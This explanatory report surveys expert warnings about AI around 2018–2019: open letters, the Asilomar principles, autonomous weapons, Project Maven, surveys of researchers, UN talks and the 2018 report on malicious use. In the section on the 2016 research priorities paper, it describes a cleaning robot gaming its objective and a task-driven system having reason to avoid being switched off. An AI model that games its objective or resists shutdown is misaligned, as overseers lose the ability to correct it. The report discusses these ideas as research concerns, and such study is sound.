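# What experts warned about AI in 2018 and 2019, and how their views were surveyed

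## Who was warning about AI in 2018 and 2019, and how were their views recorded?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines able to perceive, learn and make decisions. In 2018 and 2019 most of its progress came from machine learning, in which a program improves at a task by finding patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In those years, researchers, campaigners and company founders warned about weapons that choose their own targets, manipulation, mass surveillance, biased decisions, accidents and, further off, a loss of control over machines more capable than people. They published their warnings in open letters, reports and interviews, while academics and polling organisations surveyed expert opinion.

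### What AI could and could not do

The AI systems of the time were narrow, meaning that each did one kind of task, though some did it better than any person. *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019), a yearly collection of data from Stanford University, listed the tasks on which programs had matched or beaten people. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four games out of five against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Image classifiers mislabelled less than 3% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test on which people err about 5% of the time. Google's system for grading prostate cancer reached 70% accuracy, against an average of 61% for US pathologists in the same study. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a top professional at the strategy game StarCraft II. Perrault and colleagues cautioned readers against over-interpreting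 the list, because success at one very specific task does not show how a system would do at others.

Progress in language was harder to judge. SQuAD 2.0 tests whether a program can answer questions about a passage and recognise those the passage doesn't answer. The best score rose from 62 in May 2018 to 90 in June 2019, according to the AI Index. But the best system scored only 67.7% on grade-school science questions chosen because simple word-matching programs got them wrong. Sam Bowman of New York University, who worked on such tests, told the Index that researchers were solving them about as fast as they could invent them, but that language understanding remained unsolved. Yoav Shoham, who chaired the Index, said in *New artificial intelligence index tracks the emerging field* (2018) that computers lacked the common sense of a five-year-old.

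This record could leave an expert calm or alarmed. Shoham's comparison was reassuring, but the computing power developers used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Later results favoured those who had watched the trend in computing power. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) charts test results up to 2024, including several newer tests on which models quickly went from poor scores to better than human ones, often better than those of specialists.

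AI was also moving from research into commercial use. Perrault and colleagues put private investment in AI in 2019 at over $70 billion. They reported that 58% of the large companies in one survey had adopted AI somewhere in their business, but only 13% were taking steps against risks to fairness such as algorithmic bias. Scandals and accidents made the news. In March 2018, journalists revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data on millions of Facebook users for political campaigning, and a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In February 2019, the company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fluent paragraphs, and held back the full version for fear of misuse. The AI Index team found over 3,600 news articles on AI and ethics from mid-2018 to mid-2019. The main topics were guidelines for ethical use, data privacy, face recognition,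 biased algorithms and the role of large technology companies, rather than superintelligent machines.

### Who counted as an expert

No profession certifies people in the dangers of AI, and the word "expert" covered several groups with different knowledge. Machine learning researchers knew what the systems could do and how they failed, but that gave them no special insight into how an army or an advertiser would use the systems. Security analysts studied attackers, and social scientists studied work, law and discrimination. Company founders knew what was about to reach the market but had products to sell. Public figures such as the physicist Stephen Hawking had a large audience but no research record in AI.

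AI researchers were themselves a changing group. NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, expected 13,500 people in 2019, more than nine times its attendance in 2012, so many attendees must have been newcomers. Over 60% of new AI PhDs in 2018 went to work in industry. A survey of AI researchers therefore included many people whose employers stood to gain from the technology. Their answers could still be right, but this is a reason to notice when they warned against their own interest.

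### The terms of the debate

Writers of the period usually divided their worries into near-term and long-term concerns. Near-term concerns were about harms from existing or imminent systems, such as a biased hiring program or a crash caused by a self-driving car. Long-term concerns were about harms from much more capable systems not yet built. The distinction depended more on how capable the systems were than on when they would arrive, so someone who expected very fast progress could think a long-term concern urgent.

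In the surveys, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that do every task, or almost every task, better than human workers. The exact wording differs between surveys, and small differences matter. For example, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in 2024, reports a later survey of researchers that had one question about outperforming people at all *tasks*, called HLMI, and another about all *occupations*, called full automation of labour.

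An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would be a catastrophe but not an existential one.

### Hawking, Musk and the first replies

The best-known warnings of an AI catastrophe came several years before 2018. In mid-2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that a machine with superhuman abilities across many fields might consume the world's resources in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. Public figures soon took up the subject. According to *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?* (Rahtz, 2017), Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, did so in October 2014, Stephen Hawking in December and Bill Gates in January 2015.

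Hawking made his remark in an interview about the new software that helped him speak. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes him as saying, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) gives his reasoning at more length. He argued that a full AI would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans, held back by slow biological evolution, could not keep up. In those remarks, he did not explain why a faster-improving machine would act against people, which Bostrom had tried to explain. Musk offered more of a guess than an argument, saying that if he had to name humanity's biggest existential threat, it would probably be AI.

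Some researchers were sceptical of these warnings. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *What risks does artificial intelligence pose?* that AI able to threaten society was probably still 30 or 40 years away, but admitted that his colleagues had been giving the same estimate for 30 or 40 years. He thought climate change was more pressing. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, told a conference in 2015 that talk of a superintelligent machine making its own decisions was absurd, because engineers knew how hard it was to get any input into such systems. In January 2017 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, called the claimed existential threats "at best uninformed" and saw no sign of a coming revolution in general-purpose AI.

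Rahtz, then a young researcher in Zürich, thought that JASON had missed the point. The people who worried about superintelligence mostly agreed that it was far off but thought the stakes justified starting early. That answers an objection about timing, but it is a weaker reply to Walsh's point about priorities, since attention and money spent on a remote danger can't go to a near one. Rahtz worried instead that sensational coverage would make research on long-term risk look silly and turn the rest of the field against it.

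### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks, tried to find wording that both camps could accept. It held a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015 and then released an open letter. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge reported in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that over 70 scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January. Four days later, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots, Musk gave $10 million for research grants to put the letter into practice.

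The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is mildly worded. The signatories wrote that AI might help to end disease and poverty, that its "potential pitfalls" deserved study, and that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." It does not contain the words "extinction" or "superintelligence", which is partly why the list of signatories is remarkable. Hawking, Musk, Bostrom, Suleyman and Walsh signed, as did most of the leading figures in machine learning, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Over 8,000 people eventually joined them.

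The detail is in a longer paper with the same title, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016). Its short-term half covers jobs, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, and then four technical problems:

- Verification: proving that a system has the properties its designers specified.
- Validity: making sure that those were the right properties.
- Security: keeping intruders from manipulating the system.
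- Control: letting people correct the system once it is running.

A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the problem of validity. If it is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, it can meet that specification perfectly and still leave the floor dirty, by endlessly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again.

The long-term half covers the same four problems in systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. A system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without malice, because it cannot finish the task once it is off. Russell and colleagues argued that few researchers would confidently call the chance of systems surpassing people negligible, though they did not claim it was likely. They thought a small chance justified a modest investment, just as the small chance of a fire justifies home insurance.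 The analogy supports spending something but not any particular amount, because insurers know how often houses burn down and nobody had a comparable figure for AI. The paper also quotes a 2008–09 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose members were sceptical of an "intelligence explosion" (rapid and sustained self-improvement by machines) but still wanted more research on unexpected behaviour in complex systems.

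### The Asilomar Principles of 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, which CSER (2017) called the sequel to Puerto Rico. This time the organisers wanted to produce a set of principles, so they compiled existing proposals, surveyed attendees beforehand, had small groups rewrite the drafts and then polled everyone on each version. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) reports that at least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 final principles.

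The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) come under three headings. The five principles under Research Issues include one that developers should cooperate so that competition does not lead them to cut corners on safety. The thirteen under Ethics and Values range from privacy to avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and fire on targets by themselves once a person has activated them. One of the thirteen is value alignment, the aim of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, explained that machines will optimise whatever people tell them to, so people should ask for the world they want. The five principles under Longer-term Issues include planning for "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact.

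Ninety per cent agreement is high, but it came from people the Institute had gathered, and attendees had already revised the sentences until few objected. Dan Weld of the University of Washington signed the principles but disliked the one against assuming upper limits on future AI. He agreed with it as a scientist but thought it suggested that superhuman AI was imminent, which he saw as a distraction from job losses and from terrorists who might program AI to kill. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville defended the same principle by comparing it to cryptography, where designers routinely plan for the worst case. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) found the transparency clauses too narrow because they covered harm and court decisions, whereas many actions of advanced systems would be too subtle for the public to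 notice.

### Five ways of recording expert opinion

**Open letters and pledges.** A few people draft a text and others sign it. Those who sign a pledge also promise something about their own conduct. A letter or pledge is good evidence of what its signatories were willing to support in public, but it doesn't show how many people declined to sign, and it hides differences among those who agreed, as Weld's case shows. The number of signatures can also mislead. Nearly 7,000 people had signed the 2015 letter when *AI Magazine* printed it, and the magazine's editor noted that they included filmmakers and health-care professionals as well as computer scientists.

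In an expert report, a small group sets out an argument at length, as Brundage and colleagues did in "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" in February 2018. Readers can check each step of the argument, which they can't do when someone only signs a statement. But a report gives only its authors' views, and the JASON report shows how much the conclusion can depend on who wrote it.

In summer 2018 the Pew Research Center and Elon University invited technologists, researchers, business leaders and activists to answer in their own words, and 979 responded. An open-ended canvass like this can reveal dangers that its organisers had not thought of. But the participants were not a random sample, so the share who mentioned a danger is not a reliable estimate of the share of all experts who feared it.

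In a **fixed-list survey**, everyone rates the same items, so a researcher can rank the dangers and compare groups. The 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers used the same 13 governance challenges as a 2018 survey of the US public. However, respondents can't rate a danger that the designers left out, even if many of them worry about it.

In **probability questions**, respondents give a number, such as the chance of an extremely bad outcome or the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening. Grace and colleagues put such questions to 352 conference authors in 2016. Unlike vague words, numbers can be checked later against what happened. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the 2016 respondents gave AI an even chance of winning at StarCraft by about 2022 or 2023, and AlphaStar beat its top professional in 2019, though a win over one player may fall short of what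 the question required. But precise numbers can give a false impression of knowledge. People's answers about remote events may change when a question is reworded, even if its content stays the same, which survey researchers call a framing effect.

### Timeline, 2015 to 2019

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference and open letter on research priorities |
| July 2015 | Open letter against autonomous weapons |
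| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues survey 352 machine learning authors |
| January 2017 | Asilomar conference agrees on 23 principles |
| February 2018 | Brundage and colleagues publish the Malicious Use report |
| March 2018 | Cambridge Analytica revelations; fatal Uber test-car crash |
| Summer 2018 | Pew and Elon University canvass 979 people |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and withholds the full version |
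| September–October 2019 | Main fieldwork for the survey of 524 machine learning researchers |

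## Why did experts single out autonomous weapons?

AI researchers organised more openly against lethal autonomous weapons than against any other danger. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers and company founders signed two open letters and a pledge against such weapons, and Google employees pressed their company into giving up a military contract. The weapons seemed close at hand, and researchers had an unusually direct way to resist them, because armies needed people with their skills and those people could refuse to help.

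### What makes a weapon autonomous

Once a person activates it, a lethal autonomous weapon compares its sensor readings with a preloaded target description and fires without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Many military drones are not autonomous weapons because a pilot on the ground decides what to strike, and when and where. Some autonomous weapons use no AI at all.

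The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gives examples of weapons that are and are not autonomous. It counts a small armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria as autonomous, but not a cruise missile or a remotely piloted drone, because humans choose their targets. Cases in between are harder to classify. For example, software might pick out a vehicle and propose a strike, leaving an operator a few seconds to stop it. A person has then approved the attack but has hardly had time to judge it. Campaigners say that such weapons lack "meaningful human control", a phrase the letter uses without defining it.

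### The arguments against the weapons

The 2015 signatories emphasized how cheap autonomous weapons would be. Unlike nuclear weapons, they do not require rare materials that governments can guard, so the signatories expected every significant military power to mass-produce them. They called the weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and predicted that they would reach the black market, and then terrorists, dictators and warlords. They thought the weapons ideal for assassinations and for killing members of one ethnic group. A massacre normally takes many people willing to carry it out, but one person could launch as many autonomous weapons as they could afford. A week later, Scientific American published an invited essay titled *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

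The experts worried about an arms race even before anyone used the weapons. They wrote that if one major power pushed ahead, a global race was "virtually inevitable". Each government might prefer that nobody had such weapons, but still build them for fear that a rival would build them first. That is a reason for a treaty and not just for restraint by one country. In the 2018 pledge, published by the Future of Life Institute, the signatories added that a single group could too easily start such a race, and that governments lacked the technical tools and institutions to manage it.

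Autonomous weapons might also start or widen a war by accident. The company founders who signed the 2017 letter warned of fighting "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2017). For example, two countries might patrol a border with armed drones set to return fire. If one drone misread its sensors and shot, the other side's drones would answer at once, and the exchange could spread before any officer learned that the first shot was a mistake. If people made each decision, somebody would have time to telephone the other side. The 2015 letter also mentions the worry that leaders may go to war more readily if they don't have to risk their own soldiers.

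Another argument is about responsibility. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. If an autonomous weapon destroys a bus full of civilians, it is unclear whom a court should punish. The commander did not choose the bus, the programmer may not have known about the battle, and a machine can't stand trial. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a statement issued with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, lists this loss of accountability alongside unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks and algorithmic bias. A court might still convict a commander for launching a weapon whose behaviour he could not predict, but prosecutors would have to prove that he knew enough about the risk.

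Finally, many signatories thought it wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill. WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons* quotes the 2018 pledge's statement that "the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine." Unlike the other arguments, this one doesn't depend on a forecast. It is about who may take a life, so it would apply even to a machine that never hit a civilian, and evidence of accuracy wouldn't answer it.

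The warning about mass killing depends on the weapons working well, while the warnings about accidents and unlawful strikes depend on them often working badly. Both kinds of warning could come true, because different people would use the weapons for different ends. A warlord who wants to kill everyone in a village doesn't need a machine that can tell a farmer from a fighter. But an army that made its weapons more accurate would reduce the risk of unlawful strikes and increase the risk of assassination.

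### Why some people opposed a ban

Defenders of the weapons said that they could save lives. Even the 2015 signatories accepted that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce casualties for the side that owned them. US officials have pointed to possible benefits such as precision, according to HotNews.ro's *ONU a ratat șansa unui tratat privind ”roboții ucigași*, a Romanian report on UN talks in 2021. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin had argued for years that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than frightened or angry soldiers do. Like most of the warnings, his claim was about machines nobody had yet built. If he was right, a total ban would lead to more civilian deaths. That is why the argument about delegating the decision to kill matters so much to supporters of a ban.

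Other opponents thought that new law was unnecessary. The laws of war already apply to every weapon, and in 2019 governments endorsed principles under which people remain responsible for using autonomous weapons. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that at the 2021 talks the US delegation preferred a non-binding text, which it said would help clarify what international law requires. Russia did not want to restrict itself in advance. Existing law forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, but it was written for human decisions and does not settle how closely a person must supervise each attack.

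Doubts about whether a ban would work were harder to answer. Diplomats quoted in Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) said a treaty among dozens of countries that made no such weapons would be of little use. Campaigners replied that supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions had negotiated treaties outside the UN framework, and that most of the world had come to shun both weapons. However, the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, so that example shows how a treaty can stigmatize a weapon without binding the largest armies.

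Inspectors would also find it hard to verify a ban. They can count missiles and test a factory for traces of nerve gas, but a remotely piloted drone may differ from an autonomous one only by a software update. This weakens the comparison with chemical and biological weapons that the 2015 signatories relied on. A treaty could still be useful, since governments could agree not to buy or train with certain weapons, but each would have to trust its rivals more than under most arms agreements.

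### Two letters and a pledge

The signatories of the 2015 letter, released on 28 July at an international AI conference, asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". A ban limited to offensive weapons would still have allowed defences such as guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. Stop Killer Robots (2015) gives an early count of 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other people, so about one signatory in seven worked in the field. The total later passed 34,000. The researchers included Stuart Russell, Toby Walsh and the DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis, and the other signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

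The researchers also wanted to protect their own field. They compared themselves with chemists and biologists, most of whom have no interest in building weapons, and feared that colleagues who built them would provoke a public backlash against AI as a whole. This motive helps explain why people who disagreed about superintelligence could agree about armed drones, though it does not discredit the warning.

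In August 2017, founders of robotics and AI companies wrote directly to the UN. *Killer robots* (2017), a Future of Life Institute press release, counts 116 founders from 26 countries. Musk and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman both signed. In *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders said that they felt "especially responsible" because others might turn their technology into weapons. They welcomed a new group of government experts on the subject and offered it their engineers' advice. The press release announced a call for a ban, but Fortune (2017) noted that the letter itself was more cautious, so the claim that all 116 founders supported a ban rests on the press release.

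The pledge of July 2018 added a promise by the signatories not to help develop, make, sell or use such weapons, or to support anyone who did. They also called on governments to pass laws against them. According to the Future of Life Institute (2018), over 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries signed, along with 2,400 individuals from 90 countries. The signatories included Google DeepMind, University College London, Musk, Russell, Walsh, Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio.

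A university or start-up with no plans to make weapons gives up little by making a promise of this kind. A company with military customers gives up more, though the pledge still left it plenty of military work. Signatories could, for example, write software that found targets for human pilots, the kind of work that had just divided Google.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the US Department of Defense set up a team called Project Maven to develop software that could detect and classify objects in images. Google won an 18-month contract to work on it. The software analysed images and people decided what to do with the results, so it was not itself an autonomous weapon. But the Google employees who objected could see that software that recognised vehicles or people would also be useful for choosing targets.

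By early April 2018, over 3,000 Google employees had signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war." Several resigned. Aiken, Kagan and Page report in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (2020) that Google then announced it would not renew the contract and said it would not support the use of AI for weaponised systems. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the decision a big win for ethical AI principles. Bengio also spoke out firmly against military uses of AI.

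Others thought the employees had made a mistake. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who chaired a Pentagon advisory board, called for unprecedented partnerships between government and industry. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Department of Defense.

The same tactic failed at Microsoft. In 2018 the company announced a bid for JEDI, a large cloud computing contract with the Department of Defense, and some employees asked it to withdraw. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company should support those who defended the country and that taking part would let it influence how the military used new technology. Microsoft did not withdraw, and it won the contract in October 2019. JEDI was meant to provide computing and storage for the whole department, and staff may have been harder to rally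 against that than against a project to recognise objects in images.

Project Maven continued with other contractors after Google's concession, and in February 2025 Google removed the promise not to develop weapons from its published AI principles. The protest changed what one company did for several years, which is more than most open letters achieve, but it had much less effect on what the US military could buy.

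### What researchers said about military work

The 2019 survey gives some idea of how far other researchers shared the Google protesters' views. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the part on military work, which described three applications: lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance technology for intelligence agencies, and algorithms to improve the storage and transport of military supplies. Each respondent saw two of the three, chosen at random, and said whether researchers in their country should work on them for that country's military or intelligence agencies. Answers ran from -2 for strong opposition to 2 for strong support.

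| | Lethal autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents asked | 306 | 289 | 281 |
| Average support (-2 to 2) | -1.3 | -0.3 | 0.5 |
| Strongly opposed | 58% | 20% | 6% |
| Somewhat or strongly in favour | 7% | 28% | 44% |
| Would resign or threaten to | 31% | 11% | 2% |

Most of these researchers objected to particular military uses of AI rather than to all work for the armed forces. They generally did not oppose work on logistics, even though better logistics also helps an army fight. They were divided on surveillance and disliked autonomous weapons much more.

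Opposition to the weapons was also common across regions and in both academia and industry. Respondents who took their first degree in Europe averaged about -1.5, those from US universities -1.2 and those from Chinese universities -0.9. Academics and industry researchers gave almost identical answers. Only 41 people in the Chinese group answered this question, so its milder average is uncertain, but opposition clearly outweighed support in that group too.

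Distrust of the armed forces may have contributed. Respondents who did their research in the US gave the US military an average of 0.73 on a trust scale from 0 to 3, while the American public gave it 1.56. Researchers who expect an army to misuse AI have a reason to oppose its weapons projects even if they have no view on autonomy. However, treaties against the misuse of autonomous weapons ranked only in the middle of the survey's list of 13 issues. Researchers could refuse to build something without thinking it the most urgent problem for governments and companies to manage.

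Zhang and colleagues also asked 453 respondents about Google's decision not to renew the Maven contract. Of these, 59% supported the decision, 9% opposed it, and 23% took neither side. The question mentioned the employees' ethical concerns but gave no argument for keeping the contract. This may have raised support for the decision a little, but the gap is too wide for the wording alone to explain.

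### From intention to action

The 31% figure is a share of all 306 respondents who saw the question about autonomous weapons, but only the 225 who opposed work on the weapons were asked what they would do if their own organisation took it up. Of those 225, 42% said they would resign or threaten to resign. The answer combined the two, although threatening to resign is much easier than resigning.

Opponents more often chose quieter steps. Three-quarters said they would avoid working on the project, 69% would raise concerns with a superior, and 61% would sign a petition. About a third would speak out publicly, and under 1% would do nothing.

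Answering such a question doesn't require giving up a salary, a visa or a team one likes. Many respondents had never faced the choice, since 80% worked in academia and a third were still studying for a PhD. They were also self-selected, as only 17% of the researchers contacted completed any part of the survey. At Google, thousands of employees signed a letter but only several resigned. The comparison is loose, because most Google employees were not AI researchers and Project Maven was not an autonomous weapon, but it suggests that the 31% measures how strongly people felt better than it predicts how many would leave.

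However, few people may need to resign for this pressure to work. Google gave way after a petition, and the 2019 respondents said they were more willing to sign one than to resign. An employer who can't easily replace its best engineers has to guess how many of the signers would quit. Such pressure works only while engineers are scarce and the company cares more about keeping them than about the contract.

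### A more willing group of professionals

Aiken and her colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, found much less resistance in the spring of 2020. They surveyed people with AI skills who worked for companies in six US metropolitan areas. Of the respondents, 38% felt positive about AI projects funded by the Department of Defense in general, nearly 40% felt neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. The most common reason to take such work was the chance to solve interesting problems, and the most common objection was discomfort with how the department might use the results.

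Aiken and colleagues then ran an experiment in which they described one of five possible contracts to each respondent. Of the 21 people who read about a project to predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the US, 86% were willing to work on it. Another 19 read about a project to make US soldiers more effective with augmented-reality headsets, which lay information over what the wearer sees, and 42% (eight people) were willing. These groups were small, but the pattern held when the researchers combined the US projects with similar ones run jointly with allies: willingness was significantly higher for humanitarian work than for battlefield work. Resigning or threatening to resign was among the actions that respondents chose least often.

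The two surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest. A headset leaves the soldier to decide whether to shoot, so CSET did not ask about the kind of weapon that provoked the most opposition in 2019. The respondents also differed, since CSET surveyed industry professionals in the US, while Zhang and colleagues surveyed mostly academics in many countries. Both groups' willingness to help the military depended on the task, and both objected most to work close to the fighting. CSET later compared its results with those of a second survey and reported that most technology workers in both were willing to do defence work.

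Neither survey establishes how common refusal would be. Only 4% of the people CSET approached responded, and Aiken and colleagues warned that those who did might have different attitudes from those who didn't. Their results are good evidence against the idea that Silicon Valley as a whole refused to work with the military, but they are little help in estimating how many engineers would build a machine that chose whom to kill.

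### The weapons and the UN talks in late 2026

The 2015 signatories expected autonomous weapons to be feasible "within years, not decades", which has proved a good estimate. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that the first attack by autonomous drones might already have taken place in Libya. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have used partly autonomous drones. An operator picks the target and the drone then steers itself there, so jamming the radio link near the end of the flight does not stop it.

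Evidence of weapons that choose their own targets is weaker. Activists say drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflict zones but are not yet widely used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Outsiders can seldom check, because a wrecked drone looks much the same whether a person or a program chose its target, and published information often leaves the human role unclear. The prediction that such weapons would become as common as Kalashnikovs has not come true so far, and no war is known to have started because autonomous weapons reacted mistakenly to each other. The warning of an arms race looks better supported, since the leading military powers are developing AI weapons and resisting limits on them.

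Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In 2021 they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, which Russia, the US and others opposed. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted binding rules by the end of 2026.

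Before the members met in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations. The conference ended early on 21 November, after a night of talks, and the members agreed only to spend two more years working out an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. Campaigners blamed Russia above all for obstruction, and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) says the US and Israel also opposed binding rules. Ukraine supported or would accept a new protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), even though it was at war and had much to gain from such weapons.

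Officials and campaigners disagreed about how much the conference had achieved. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement significant and told reporters that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Those states could write a treaty without the countries that object, as supporters of the landmine ban did, but it would not bind Russia or the US unless they joined.

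## What did the 2018 report on malicious use forecast?

In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) warned in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that criminals, terrorists and repressive governments might turn ordinary commercial AI against people. They expected AI to make many kinds of attack cheaper, so that more people could carry them out against more victims. Thieves were reportedly using a cloned voice within about a year. Heavily automated hacking did not appear until 2025, and nobody is known to have carried out the kind of robot assassination described in the report.

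### How the authors worked

The report grew out of a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired the workshop. Specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and the participants then split into groups to discuss possible attacks and defences. A smaller group stayed for the second day and voted on which defences seemed useful and achievable. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft and sent it to all the attendees and some outside experts.

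The report had 26 authors from 14 institutions, according to Gizmodo's *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future*, including staff of OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. The authors admitted they still disagreed about many things. The workshop's rules kept participants' remarks anonymous, so readers can't tell who argued for what.

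The report considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that was plausible within five years, which means by February 2023. In the University of Cambridge's press release, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, a co-author spoke of the next five to ten years, and newspapers repeated the longer period. The choice of period matters because much of the best evidence of AI-assisted hacking dates from after 2023. The report also states that its scenarios are not definitive forecasts and that some might never happen even if they become possible. Its firmest prediction was a general one, that attempts to use AI maliciously would increase as AI spread through society.

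"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" covers only deliberate harm. It leaves out accidents, mass unemployment, companies cutting corners on safety to beat their rivals, and wars that escalate because autonomous weapons react too fast, calling such threats "real, important, and urgent" but beyond its scope. It also mostly leaves out the concentration of power in a few organisations, which some people at the workshop thought was the biggest danger. The report is therefore a poor guide to what its authors feared most, since they might have ranked an excluded danger higher.

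### Why AI would help attackers

Brundage and colleagues began with six properties of AI that matter for security:

- **Dual use.** The same technology can serve good and bad ends. A drone that delivers parcels is not very different from one that delivers explosives.
- **Efficiency and scale.** A trained system can often do a task more cheaply than a person, and its owner can run many copies.
- **Superhuman performance.** Programs had already overtaken the best players of chess and Go, and the authors saw no reason why harmful tasks should be different.
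- **Anonymity and distance.** An attacker who sends a machine doesn't have to be at the scene or look at the victim.
- **Rapid diffusion.** Other researchers often reproduced a new algorithm within days or weeks, and many published their code.
- **New weaknesses.** AI systems make mistakes that no person would. For example, small changes to a picture of a stop sign can make a program misread it.

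They concluded that these properties would change the threats people face in three ways. First, existing threats would expand, with spear phishing as the main example. In ordinary phishing, a criminal sends the same fraudulent message to thousands of people and hopes a few will fall for it. A spear phisher studies one person and writes as a friend or colleague would, which works better but takes much more labour.

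The cost of labour limits whom criminals can profitably attack. Suppose a tailored message takes $30 worth of a criminal's time and fools one person in ten. Each success then costs $300, so only people with more than $300 to steal are worth attacking. If software cuts the cost of a message to three cents, each success costs 30 cents and almost anyone becomes a worthwhile target. Software also lets criminals target people whose language they can't write. The saving is smaller in practice if writing was never the main expense, since a thief must also move the stolen money without being caught.

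New threats would also appear, because AI could do things that people can't. Most people cannot imitate a stranger's voice convincingly, but speech software was getting better at it. AI could steer every drone in a swarm too large for a team of human pilots. The defenders' own AI would also give attackers new weaknesses to exploit. If many self-driving cars ran the same software, one trick that fooled it could make them all crash at once.

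Finally, the authors expected the typical attack to change. Attacks would become more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace, and would exploit the weaknesses of AI systems more often. Until then, attackers had usually had to choose between reaching many people and deceiving each one well, and AI would reduce the need to choose.

### Forecasts for computers and for the physical world

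The report covers digital, physical and political security, the last of which concerns propaganda and surveillance. Brundage and colleagues had some evidence that the digital attacks they feared were technically realistic. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had built a program that wrote tweets matched to each reader's interests, and many readers clicked on the links. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, had held a contest in which programs attacked one another while defending themselves, though the winner did badly against human experts. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack by real criminals that had used AI. But in a 2017 survey of people at Black Hat, a security conference, 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within a year.

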